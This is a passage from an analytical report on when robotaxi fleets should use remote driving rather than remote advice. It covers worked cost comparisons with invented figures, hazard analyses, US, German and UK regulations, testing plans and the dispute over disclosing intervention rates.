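In the table, a field crew takes 30 minutes to recover a stuck vehicle and a remote driver takes three, so remote driving saves 27 minutes. A crash costs $10,000. These figures and the harm per minute are all invented.

| Place | Harm per minute | Harm avoided in 27 minutes | Break-even crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking bay at night | $0.10 | $2.70 | 1 in 3,700 |
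| Quiet street | $2 | $54 | 1 in 185 |
| Busy junction | $50 | $1,350 | 1 in 7 |

The $2 figure is about right for a street that an emergency vehicle uses once a week, if delaying one causes $20,000 of harm on average.

The same operator can therefore be safe enough for one place and not for another. If Tesla's five reported crashes came from 1,000 remote drives, the rate would be 1 in 200, close to the break-even rate for the quiet street. If they came from 10,000, the rate would be 1 in 2,000, which is safe enough for the quiet street but not for the parking bay.

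### Changing the inputs

The break-even probability rises in proportion to the harm per minute and the minutes saved, and falls in proportion to the crash cost. For the quiet street:

| Change | Break-even crash probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 185 |
| Remote driving saves 7 minutes | 1 in 714 |
| Remote driving saves 60 minutes | 1 in 83 |
| A crash costs $2,000 | 1 in 37 |
| A crash costs $50,000 | 1 in 926 |
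| Only 60% of remote drives succeed | 1 in 333 |

The seven-minute case applies if a field crew arrives within 10 minutes, as California's SB 1246 would require. The last row assumes that the company sends the crew only after the remote driver has failed, so each failure adds three minutes.

Harm per minute is rarely constant, because traffic delay grows with the square of the blockage time. On the earlier street, where 10 cars arrive each minute and six can squeeze past, shortening a blockage from 30 minutes to three saves about 2,500 vehicle-minutes. If an hour of a driver's time is worth $20, that is $832, or $31 for each minute cut from the blockage. Shortening a 10-minute blockage to three saves only $12 per minute. So *h* should be the average harm per minute over the minutes that remote driving would save.

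Crash cost is the hardest input to estimate because a few severe injuries can dominate it. Suppose an ordinary crash costs $10,000 and one with a severe injury costs $5 million (again, both invented):

| Share of crashes with a severe injury | Average crash cost | Break-even on the quiet street |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | 1 in 185 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $15,000 | 1 in 280 |
| 1 in 100 | $60,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
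| 1 in 20 | $260,000 | 1 in 4,800 |

There are too few crash reports to settle this yet. None of the first three Tesla crashes caused a severe injury, but with only three crashes, the true share of crashes that cause severe injury could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. A low speed cap should reduce that share.

Waiting also carries a crash risk, because another driver may hit the stopped car or the technician who comes to fetch it. Suppose the chance of such a crash during the 27 minutes is 1 in 2,000 and its cost is $100,000. Remote driving then avoids another $50 of expected harm, and the break-even probability on the quiet street rises from 1 in 185 to 1 in 96. On a freeway, this expected harm could easily outweigh the traffic delay.

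### Trying advice first

A fleet can offer several kinds of help and move to a stronger one when a weaker one fails. The next table compares four designs over 100 stops of the invented fleet, under these assumptions:

- Advice takes one minute when it works, and the operator gives up after two minutes when it doesn't.
- A scripted move then takes one minute, remote driving three, and a field crew 30.
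- A remote drive has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10,000 crash, so its expected crash cost is $10. For a scripted move the expected cost is $1, and for advice it is zero.

| Design | Minutes stopped | Remote drives | Total harm at $0.10 a minute | At $2 | At $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, field crew | 410 | 0 | $41 | $820 | $20,500 |
| Advice, scripted move, field crew | 330 | 0 | $43 | $670 | $16,510 |
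| Advice, scripted move, limited driving, field crew | 231 | 7 | $103 | $542 | $11,630 |
| Remote driving, field crew | 390 | 100 | $1,039 | $1,780 | $20,500 |

Using remote driving for every stop is a poor choice in all three places because it risks a crash in 90 cases that advice would have solved faster. Advice also causes crashes occasionally, so assuming that its errors cost nothing is too favourable. But at $2 a minute, those errors would have to cost more than $12 per stop before driving first became better than using all four kinds of help in order.

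At $2 and $50, the scripted move is good value because it removes 80 minutes of stopping for $10 of crash risk. Limited driving removes another 99 minutes for $70. In the parking bay, neither is worth the risk.

### When to move to the next step

Senator Markey asked all seven US companies for their escalation procedures. None of them gave a time limit or a maximum number of attempts.

Trying everything else before driving, as Tesla requires, can take too long. Suppose another attempt at advice takes *s* minutes and works with probability *q*, while remote driving takes *d* minutes. Driving now costs *hd* + *pC*. Trying advice once more costs *hs*, and if it fails, the cost of driving comes on top. The extra attempt is worthwhile when:

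*q* > *s* / (*d* + *pC*/*h*)

The term *pC*/*h* expresses the crash risk of one remote drive as an equivalent time spent blocking the road. It is five minutes on the quiet street and 12 seconds at the busy junction, so the operator should give up on advice sooner at the junction. In the parking bay, remote driving fails the break-even test at a crash risk of 1 in 1,000, so the next step there is to send a field crew.

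Suppose the first attempt at advice has a 60% chance of working, the second 25% and the third 10%:

| Place | Next step | Try advice again if its chance exceeds | Attempts before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking bay | Field crew | 3% | At least 3 |
| Quiet street | Remote driving | 12.5% | 2 |
| Busy junction | Remote driving | 31% | 1 |

Brecht and colleagues would skip advice in scenes that call for remote driving, such as those where the car has to negotiate with other road users. This is compatible with the formula, since advice is unlikely to work there.

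The company also has to decide when to send the field crew. Sending it five minutes early costs little if the car turns out to need it, but wastes a trip if it doesn't. If a wasted trip costs $40, the crew should leave early for the busy junction when the chance of needing it is above 14%, and for the quiet street only when that chance is above 80%.

Whatever the formula gives, the operator should not drive remotely if someone may be under the car, if the cameras don't show the whole path, or if the link is worse than the design allows. The vehicle must also be able to stop safely there without the link. The ADS may not be able to do this in a place where it needed help, so Brettin and colleagues suggest a separate onboard system whose only job is to bring the vehicle to a safe stop.

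They also mention possible exceptions that need more study, such as a passenger in imminent danger or a natural disaster. In those cases, where the *h* in the break-even argument is very large, driving without a dependable fallback might still prevent more harm than it risks.

Researchers in Munich proposed a simpler safeguard called a free corridor. The operator sees the path the car would follow while braking if the link failed, and must keep that path clear. At 10 mph the path is only a few metres long. But roadworks can make it hard to keep clear, and a pedestrian may step into it from behind a parked van.

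### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. Suppose a blockage delays 500 drivers by two minutes each, and moving the car sooner carries a small risk of breaking a cyclist's leg. Moving the car sooner may result in less total harm, but the cyclist gains nothing from it. A city could reasonably count injuries to people outside the car more heavily, which has the same effect as raising *C*.

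Passengers may also object to remote driving, because choosing a car that drives itself doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to let a stranger drive it over a mobile network. The company can tell passengers before the ride that an operator may take over, ask for their consent before it happens, and let them get out first if the place is safe. It also has to decide in advance what to do if passengers are asleep or don't answer. Moving an empty car needs no passenger consent, but it can still injure people outside.

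The formula treats each stop separately, which is wrong when many cars stop together and compete for the same operators. Operators should then first help the cars for which each minute of work prevents the most harm. Three minutes of driving that prevent $54 of harm prevent $18 a minute, so one minute of advice that prevents $30 is a better use of an operator's time, even though it prevents less harm in total.

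A surge also changes how many minutes remote driving saves. Field crews take longer when dozens of cars need them, which increases the saving, but a remote driver who isn't free for 50 minutes saves little. A buyer should therefore calculate the break-even point separately for an ordinary day and for a blackout.

Finally, if remote drivers can rescue cars for a few dollars each time, the company has less reason to teach the ADS to handle obstacles such as parked lorries. But remote help can also lead to a better ADS. Motional's letter to Markey describes path plans reviewed by its remote staff as potential training data that should reduce the need for help over time, and remote drives could supply similar data. The company could lower its target for remote drives per million miles each year, so that managers notice if operators are compensating for a problem that engineers should fix.

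### Security

A link that lets an employee drive a car could also let an attacker drive it. Unlike the risk of operator error, this risk exists all year, even if the company rarely uses remote driving.

Suppose remote driving adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that does $50 million of damage. Both numbers are invented, and nobody has good data for either. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. In the invented fleet, adding limited driving to the other kinds of help prevents about $15,000 of harm a year at $2 a minute, and about $586,000 at $50 a minute. The security risk alone would therefore rule out remote driving for a fleet on quiet streets, even if its operators never crashed. The risk would matter much less for a fleet that often gets stuck at busy junctions.

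The seven companies' letters to Markey describe several protections. Tesla's operators can't connect to a car at will, because internal software assigns each connection. Waymo gives each account only the functions its agent is certified to use, and agents can't access the system that enforces this limit. Zoox uses an isolated wireless network that only authorised devices can join. These measures would also make it harder for a dishonest employee to misuse these systems.

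Limits on remote driving are more secure when the vehicle enforces them. An attacker who takes over the control centre can remove a 10 mph cap that is enforced there. If the vehicle enforces the cap and accepts driving commands only after it has stopped and requested help, the attacker has to compromise the vehicle as well. The vehicle should also be able to refuse a second takeover for some time after the first, so that an attacker with one stolen login can't move hundreds of cars.

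An attacker could also exploit an advisory design, by answering the cars' questions wrongly or leaving them all waiting. Besides driving, Tesla's remote commands include unlocking the doors, rebooting systems and changing the destination. The comparison should therefore count only the risk that remote driving adds, which is mainly that an attacker could steer a car into people.

### Published hazard analyses

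Safety engineers have methods for finding the hazards that such a comparison should include. One is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed for complex systems that rely on software. As *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains, the analyst takes each command in a system and considers four ways it could lead to a hazard, then looks for the causes. The method treats a missing command as seriously as a wrong one, so it can cover both a remote-driving crash and a stranded car. The table applies the four ways to the two designs:

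| How a command can be unsafe | Remote driving | Remote advice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The operator drives into a barricade | The assistant reports that a loading school bus is inactive |
| Nobody gives it when the car needs it | No remote driver is free, and the car blocks a junction | No assistant answers, and the car blocks a junction |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The brake command arrives after the car has reached the kerb | The approval arrives after the signal has changed |
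| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The operator lets go before the ADS has taken over | The ADS keeps ignoring an area after a real obstacle has appeared there |

*Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2021) applied STPA to remote operation and identified loss of the network connection as a cause of hazards. *Hazard Analysis of Action Loops for Automated Vehicle Remote Operation* used STPA to study how remote drivers, dispatchers and the vehicle's automation affect one another. It found familiar problems, such as an operator misunderstanding the scene, as well as poorly synchronised and misaligned control, for example when two parties act on the same car at different times or for different purposes.

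STPA doesn't estimate how often a hazard occurs. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, combined a hazard analysis with a simulation of one particular failure, in which a remotely driven car loses its link and brakes to a standstill in its lane. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of a straight urban road, each with one vehicle following another. They then simulated whether the follower would hit the braking car. The ranges come from two models of how the following driver brakes:

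| Following driver's reaction time | Collisions when the car brakes firmly (3.4 m/s²) | When it brakes half as hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |

If the car brakes hard, the driver behind may hit it. The researchers argue that these collisions would add to those that already happen, because human drivers rarely brake that hard without a visible reason. Gentler braking protects the driver behind, but the car travels further and may hit something in front.

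The percentages are not crash rates, because the simulation doesn't cover how often a link fails or how often another vehicle follows closely. A buyer would need both to work out *p*. The danger also comes mostly from driving remotely at normal traffic speed. A car pulling away from a standstill at 10 mph should be at much less risk, since drivers behind it have usually slowed or stopped already.

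A method from shipping comes closer to weighing benefits as well as hazards. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes a risk tool from the European Maritime Safety Agency for autonomous ships. The tool combines the worst outcome of each scenario, the effectiveness of the safeguards, and the ship's exposure to the conditions that make the scenario possible. The remote centre counts as a safeguard, and its rating depends partly on operators' response time and workload. By the same principle, remote driving of cars would rate as a weak safeguard during a surge if operators took too long to respond.

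None of this replaces the fleet's own data. The two analyses by Brettin and colleagues show what might go wrong with remote driving, but they can't show whether it is worth the risk because they assign no value to the harm from a crash or a blocked road.

### When to allow remote driving

The argument for remote driving is strongest for a fleet that has slow field crews and often gets stuck in places where a stopped vehicle does a lot of harm. At a busy junction, remote driving lowers expected harm even if one drive in eight ends in a $10,000 crash, and a trained operator seems very unlikely to do that badly at 10 mph.

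The incidents collected by Tandon and colleagues include stops in such places. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time on the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked access to the neighbourhood. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. A remote driver might have moved some of these cars a few metres to a better place, if the links worked and a driver was free.

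Advice also has a weakness that better staff can't fix. The experts in the Munich workshop noted that an assistant generally can't change a decision once the vehicle has received it, whereas a remote driver can respond as the scene changes. Advice also can't help if the ADS has failed, which matters most for vehicles without a steering wheel.

### When to refuse it

The argument against remote driving is strongest when few stops need it, because the company must still train drivers, keep them in practice and protect the link. In the invented fleet, at $2 a minute, limited driving prevents only $1,280 of harm a month, which is less than one full-time operator would cost.

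Even Amit Rosenzweig, whose company Ottopia sells remote operation systems, argues in The Robot Report that direct control is a mistake at a busy construction site, where the car's sensors may have a better view of the surroundings than the operator. He proposes that the operator choose or draw a path instead.

For stops where the ADS rejects every path, a buyer should compare remote driving with other uses of the same money, such as a faster field crew. If the crew in the example arrived in 15 minutes instead of 30, the design with advice and scripted moves would cause $460 of harm per 100 stops at $2 a minute. Adding limited driving would reduce that to $452, saving only $8 before the cost of training or security. At $50 a minute, it would still save $1,880.

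## Meeting the rules and checking the design in service

The design with the lowest estimated cost must still be legal where the fleet operates, and the estimates must prove accurate on real streets. Laws seldom dictate whether a company uses remote driving or remote advice, but they affect the cost of each by regulating whom a company may hire, how fast staff must answer, and who is responsible for a mistake.

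### California

California has the most detailed US rules. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless fleets, adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The regulations put into effect AB 1777, a 2024 law. From 1 July 2026, companies whose cars run without a human operator on board must keep a dedicated phone line for emergency services (California Legislature, 2026). Each car must also have a two-way voice device that connects nearby officials to a remote human operator.

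The rules treat remote drivers and remote assistants differently. The table follows the January 2026 text of the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This was the last version the agency released for comment, so a company should check each entry against the final order. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staff requirements to commercial fleets.

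| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid for the type of vehicle, held for three years | A valid driving licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in three years; no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten | No equivalent condition |
| Personal permit | Required | Unclear |
| Training | Certification for each kind of driving task | Certification for each kind of request |
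| What the company must describe | The driving tasks, when they may occur, who is available, and how it limits fatigue | How it assigns requests and decides how many staff it needs |

The permit for assistants is unclear because the January text appears to delete it, while the April announcement still mentions permits for both groups.

The staff rules in the January text do not specify where remote staff must work or which country must have issued an assistant's licence, so Waymo's assistants in the Philippines, who hold local licences, would seem to qualify. SB 1246, which would also require technicians to arrive within 10 minutes, could change this. The California Legislature summarises a version that would require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version that would extend both requirements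 to assistants, which would rule out about half of Waymo's remote staff for Californian cars. The bill would also require companies to maintain enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions.

#### The 30-second rule

Staff who know the car's situation must pick up calls on the emergency line within 30 seconds, and the same limit applies to the voice device in the car. A company can use the queueing formula from the staffing section to estimate how many people this requires. In the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers' calls to Waymo lasted about five minutes on average, including time on hold. If 12 such calls arrive in an hour, two people who do nothing else would miss the limit on about 30% of calls. Three people would miss it on 7%. Four would miss it on 1.5% and would be a small addition to a staff of 70.

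#### Moving the car

Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency official move it, or make it move as the official directs. An advisory design can usually meet this requirement if the car has a steering wheel, because staff can let a firefighter drive it. This is harder with a car like Tesla's Cybercab, which has no ordinary controls. Because the requirement lists these abilities as alternatives, a company might technically comply with a car that its staff can stop but cannot move.

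The January text requires the company to describe how it will support a car in a minimal risk condition, including the response time and the number and location of staff. It sets no deadline for clearing the road.

Emergency officials may also close an area to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the agency reworded this duty after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the law. An immobilised car cannot carry out the instruction, even if the company sends it in time. The DMV may restrict or suspend a permit when cars violate a closure, depending on the circumstances, so a car that rejects every path out of a fire scene still puts the company's permit at risk.

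#### Who answers for a violation

When a car breaks a traffic law in autonomous mode, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The notice can also cover a violation that follows a remote assistant's wrong answer, because the ADS is still driving. Remote driving seems to fall outside the DMV's definition of autonomous mode, so a remote driver might be personally responsible for a violation, as a driver in the car would be.

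California permits both remote driving and remote advice, and its rules make advice cheaper to staff. But the duties it places on companies towards emergency services favour remote driving, because they give an advantage to a company that can reliably get a car out of the road.

### Texas, Germany and the United Kingdom

Texas regulates the company but says little about its remote staff. A 2025 law, SB 2807, requires a company to have state authorisation to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The Texas DMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) gave 28 May 2026 as the earliest compliance date. If the ADS is engaged during a traffic violation, the company that holds the authorisation receives the citation. The chapter's eight sections cover matters such as applications, updated documents and sanctions, but none sets licence, location or response-time requirements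 for remote staff.

The company must also give the state's public safety department a plan for how emergency services should interact with its vehicles. The city of Austin asked for more, including joint training and a round-the-clock emergency contact, but the Texas DMV replied that this was outside its authority. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to robotaxis that blocked first responders, but the DMV's rules favour neither remote driving nor remote advice. A city that wants calls answered within 30 seconds may have to negotiate for it.

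Germany has separate laws for remote driving and remote advice. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving comes close to requiring remote advice. The vehicle proposes a manoeuvre, and a person called the technical supervisor approves it or switches the vehicle off. The supervisor needs a driving licence and a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. If the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay, with no time limit given in seconds, and take the steps needed to protect traffic. The vehicle's keeper must carry liability insurance that also covers the supervisor.

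Remote driving has been legal in Germany since 1 December 2025 under a five-year trial ordinance. The authorities must approve the vehicle and its operating area. The remote driver needs a suitable licence and special training, and has the same legal duties as a driver in the car. German law therefore favours remote advice over remote driving for a driverless fleet that occasionally gets stuck.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also suits remote advice better than remote driving. A vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Shi and colleagues require an assistant to keep watching after telling the ADS to ignore an object, which might take the journey outside this definition. When nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding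 to problems. The Act leaves most details, such as staff qualifications and response times, to later regulations.

In separate advice to the government on remote driving in 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended a ban on driving British vehicles from abroad, because UK authorities could not enforce the law against the driver. Remote drivers would be responsible for their own mistakes, but the company would be responsible for a failed connection or faulty equipment. Victims would receive compensation without having to prove who was at fault. These are only recommendations, but they suggest what a British licence for remote driving might require.

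### US federal proposals

No federal standard covered remote assistance when Senator Markey published his findings on 31 March 2026. His office announced the same day that he was working on a bill to regulate it (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The bill would set standards for where remote staff work, their qualifications, acceptable latency and company reporting. Companies did not yet have a text to comply with.

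In a letter, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the use of remote staff. He accepted that they are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard.

An earlier Markey bill would be more useful for comparing designs. The AV Safety Data Act, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would make companies report unplanned stoppages and miles travelled. Outsiders could then calculate how often each company's cars get stuck.

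FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) describes a House discussion draft of the SELF DRIVE Act that would override state restrictions on autonomous vehicles. If Congress passed such a law, the survival of duties like California's 30-second rule would depend on the law's exact wording. An emergency line also shortens blockages, so companies would have a reason to keep one even if the state no longer required it.

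### The industry's best practice and Waymo's audit

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) published its best practice for remote assistance in 2023. AutoVision News explains that it divides the process into three steps: the vehicle collects data, a defined trigger prompts a request, and the assistant responds. The document also includes ideas for training assistants. Aurora helped lead the work on the document's definitions, according to Interiano, and says its remote assistance conforms to the best practice.

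Because the practice assigns safety entirely to the ADS, frequent requests count only as a business problem. Koopman told AutoVision News that a confused vehicle could be dangerous if it fails to send a request and drives on. A company therefore can't judge its triggers only by how few requests they produce.

In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance against the best practice. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the auditors spent several days at one of its facilities observing training and daily work, and examined whether the staff's activities counted as assistance or remote driving. The auditors confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the best practice. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

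This is good evidence that Waymo trains its assistants as it says and that they do not drive, but weak evidence about how often they are wrong. If assistants gave one wrong answer in a thousand, an auditor who watched 500 answers would have a 61% chance of seeing no mistakes. A visit on ordinary days also can't show how the centre copes with a blackout.

The audit also could not test whether remote advice is safety-critical, because it measured Waymo against a best-practice document that assumes it is not. The assistant who let a car pass the school bus in Austin could have followed every procedure in that document and still given the wrong answer.

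### Testing before launch

A company can test most of what an audit misses, and should do so with the vehicles, software and staff it plans to use in service.

**Staged faults** show which kinds of stop each design can end. On a closed course, testers can park a lorry across the lane, lay out misleading roadworks, create a false obstacle and disable part of the ADS. Staff then try advice, a scripted move and remote driving in turn, while testers record which methods work and how long each takes. In some scenes the correct response should be not to move, such as when there is a dummy under the car, a chain across an exit or a path that leaves the cameras' view. The results give the buyer a first estimate of how many stops only remote driving can end, the number that matters most in the cost comparison.

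**Link-loss tests** should interrupt a session at the worst moments, such as halfway through a turn or during the handover back to the ADS. The car detects a complete loss of connection at once, so testers should also create faults that are harder to detect. They should freeze the video while commands still get through, delay only one direction, and make the delay fluctuate. For remote driving, the car passes if it stops within the space the operator had kept clear. For remote advice, it passes if it discards an approval that arrives too late.

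**Wrong-answer trials** need to measure separately how often assistants are wrong and how often the ADS acts on a wrong answer. The company can measure the first by slipping recorded scenes with known answers, not connected to a moving car, into the assistants' normal queue. If assistants get ten of 10,000 wrong, the true rate is probably between 5 and 18 in 10,000. Engineers can measure the second by replaying scenes in simulation and deliberately giving the ADS false information.

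If assistants answer one question in a thousand wrongly and the software acts on a fifth of those wrong answers, one question in 5,000 leads to a bad action. This calculation is valid only if the scenes that mislead assistants are no harder than average for the software. They may well be harder, because low sun or a half-hidden bus makes a scene difficult for assistants and software alike. The simulations should therefore include the scenes that the assistants got wrong.

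Surge drills test the whole centre. Simulated cars send far more requests than usual, while testers phone the emergency line and ask for one particular car to move. The company measures how long requests wait, how quickly staff find the urgent car, and how long the person in charge takes to suspend the service. Staff should not know the date in advance. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, so a company with similar shifts should run at least one drill in the last hour of a night shift.

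One drill should also remove half the staff, as an evacuation might. In the earlier blackout example, 1,500 cars waited an average of 10 minutes with 70 people on duty. With 35, the wait would be 32 minutes unless backup offices in other cities had staff to spare.

### How many sessions are enough

The 3/*n* limit from the section on remote-driving errors shows how much doubt a perfect test record leaves. It follows from the chance of *n* sessions in a row without a crash, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each session has a probability *p* of ending in one. At 95% confidence, the limit is the crash rate that makes this chance 5%:

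(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. One crash raises the number of sessions needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 from about 30,000 to about 47,000, and two crashes raise it to about 63,000.

California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a light-duty fleet can start commercial service. This testing is useful for judging ordinary driving, but it provides little evidence about rescues. If a car needs human help once every 1,000 miles, 50,000 miles produce only 50 sessions. Even with no crashes in those 50, the true crash rate could be as high as 6% per session.

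Many fleets can't realistically wait for 30,000 real rescues. The hypothetical fleet in the cost comparison makes about 70 remote drives a month, so it would need 36 years. Staged sessions on a closed course can provide some of the data if they are as difficult as real rescues. The company can also count events that are more common than crashes, such as automatic braking during remote driving. It needs only 300 sessions without such an event to show that they occur in fewer than 1 in 100 sessions. But this method assumes that these events are linked to crashes, and a safeguard that prevents light scrapes may do nothing to prevent severe crashes.

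Earlier remote sessions are weaker evidence after a major software update or a move to a new city. A sensible company would start with a few cars in places where a stopped car does little harm, and expand only while the results stay within limits it set beforehand.

### What to record after launch

| Record | Warning sign | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions by type: advice, scripted move, remote driving | Remote drives increase but stops do not | Staff give up on advice too early, or an update made the ADS reject more paths |
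| Advice that the ADS accepts and refuses | Refusals increase | The ADS has become more cautious, or assistants suggest worse paths |
| | Refusals almost disappear | The ADS may no longer be checking advice properly |
| Wrong answers | Reviewers find none for months | The review is too small or too lenient |
| Time immobile | The typical stop stays short but the longest stops get longer | Too few specialists or field crews |
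| Field recoveries | Many occur at one place or after one update | A fault in the map or software that more staff will not fix |
| Contacts under remote control | Staff find damage that no operator reported | Operators can't see or feel contacts, so earlier counts are too low |
| Answer time on the emergency line | Calls wait longer than 30 seconds during surges | The line shares its staff with the general queue |

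Recorded contacts should include light scrapes and anything the vehicle hits during a scripted move, because the Houston crash showed that a nudge can be hard to tell from remote driving in a short account. Inspecting the vehicle after every remote drive would find damage that the operator did not notice.

A company should check a random sample of its remote advisers' answers, because a review of only complaints and crashes will miss wrong answers that released a car onto a road that happened to be empty. If a fleet's advisers give 72,000 answers a day and get one in a thousand wrong, reviewers who check 500 random answers a day will find an error about every two days. Reviewers should also check every answer that allowed a car to pass a school bus, because such answers are rare and a mistake could kill a child.

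A company should record where a car was immobile as well as for how long. The California DMV's drafts list several situations that a company could use as categories, including cars that block an emergency vehicle or a fire station, stop on railway tracks, or obstruct the same road as other cars from the same fleet.

The state's immobilisation reports will help, since an applicant for a commercial driverless permit has to submit 12 months of them, but using them to compare designs requires care. The DMV's definition of manual intervention covers a human who drives a car with ordinary controls and a remote driver who supports a car that lacks them. A car that starts moving again after remote advice may not count. A fleet could therefore look better in these reports simply because its staff resolve more stops with advice, even if its cars need just as much help.

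Small counts also vary by chance. If a fleet normally has four field recoveries a week, six or seven is unremarkable. Ten or more would happen by chance in fewer than one week in a hundred, so it is reasonable to stop expanding at that point and look for a cause.

### The dispute over disclosure

Companies already hold most of these records. Motional logs its remote interactions, May Mobility records its assistants' screens, and Tesla audits a selection of sessions every week. Waymo breaks its request rate down by city and time of day. But the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff intervene.

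Their letters give different reasons for withholding the figures. Waymo calls them trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. It adds that the raw number of requests is not a meaningful measure, because its cars resolve most of them before anybody answers. Tesla also cites trade secrets. May Mobility argues that its rate changes constantly and that companies count differently, so a comparison could mislead. Nuro warns of risks to security, privacy and confidential information. Aurora says only that the frequency "varies", and offers to discuss proprietary details privately. Motional and Zoox give neither a rate nor a specific reason for omitting it.

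Markey's office replies that the public needs the figures to judge how autonomous the cars are. It finds Tesla's refusal to provide them especially worrying because Tesla's staff can drive the cars remotely.

The companies have a point about requests. A car that requests confirmation as a precaution may be safer than one that never does, and publishing the raw count could encourage companies to make their cars request it less often. This objection does not apply to outcomes such as field recoveries, minutes spent blocking a lane and contacts under remote control, which mean much the same at every company and reveal little about how the software works. A regulator could require companies to report these outcomes using common definitions, while leaving the request rate confidential.

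A buyer or a city does not have to wait for that. Waymo said it objected to putting the data in a letter that might become public without legal protection, and a contract with a confidentiality clause provides that protection. The contract can require the supplier to provide the records in the table every month, separately for each city and software version, and let the buyer inspect a random sample of sessions. If a supplier refuses even on those terms, the buyer can't check any of the estimates used to choose the design.
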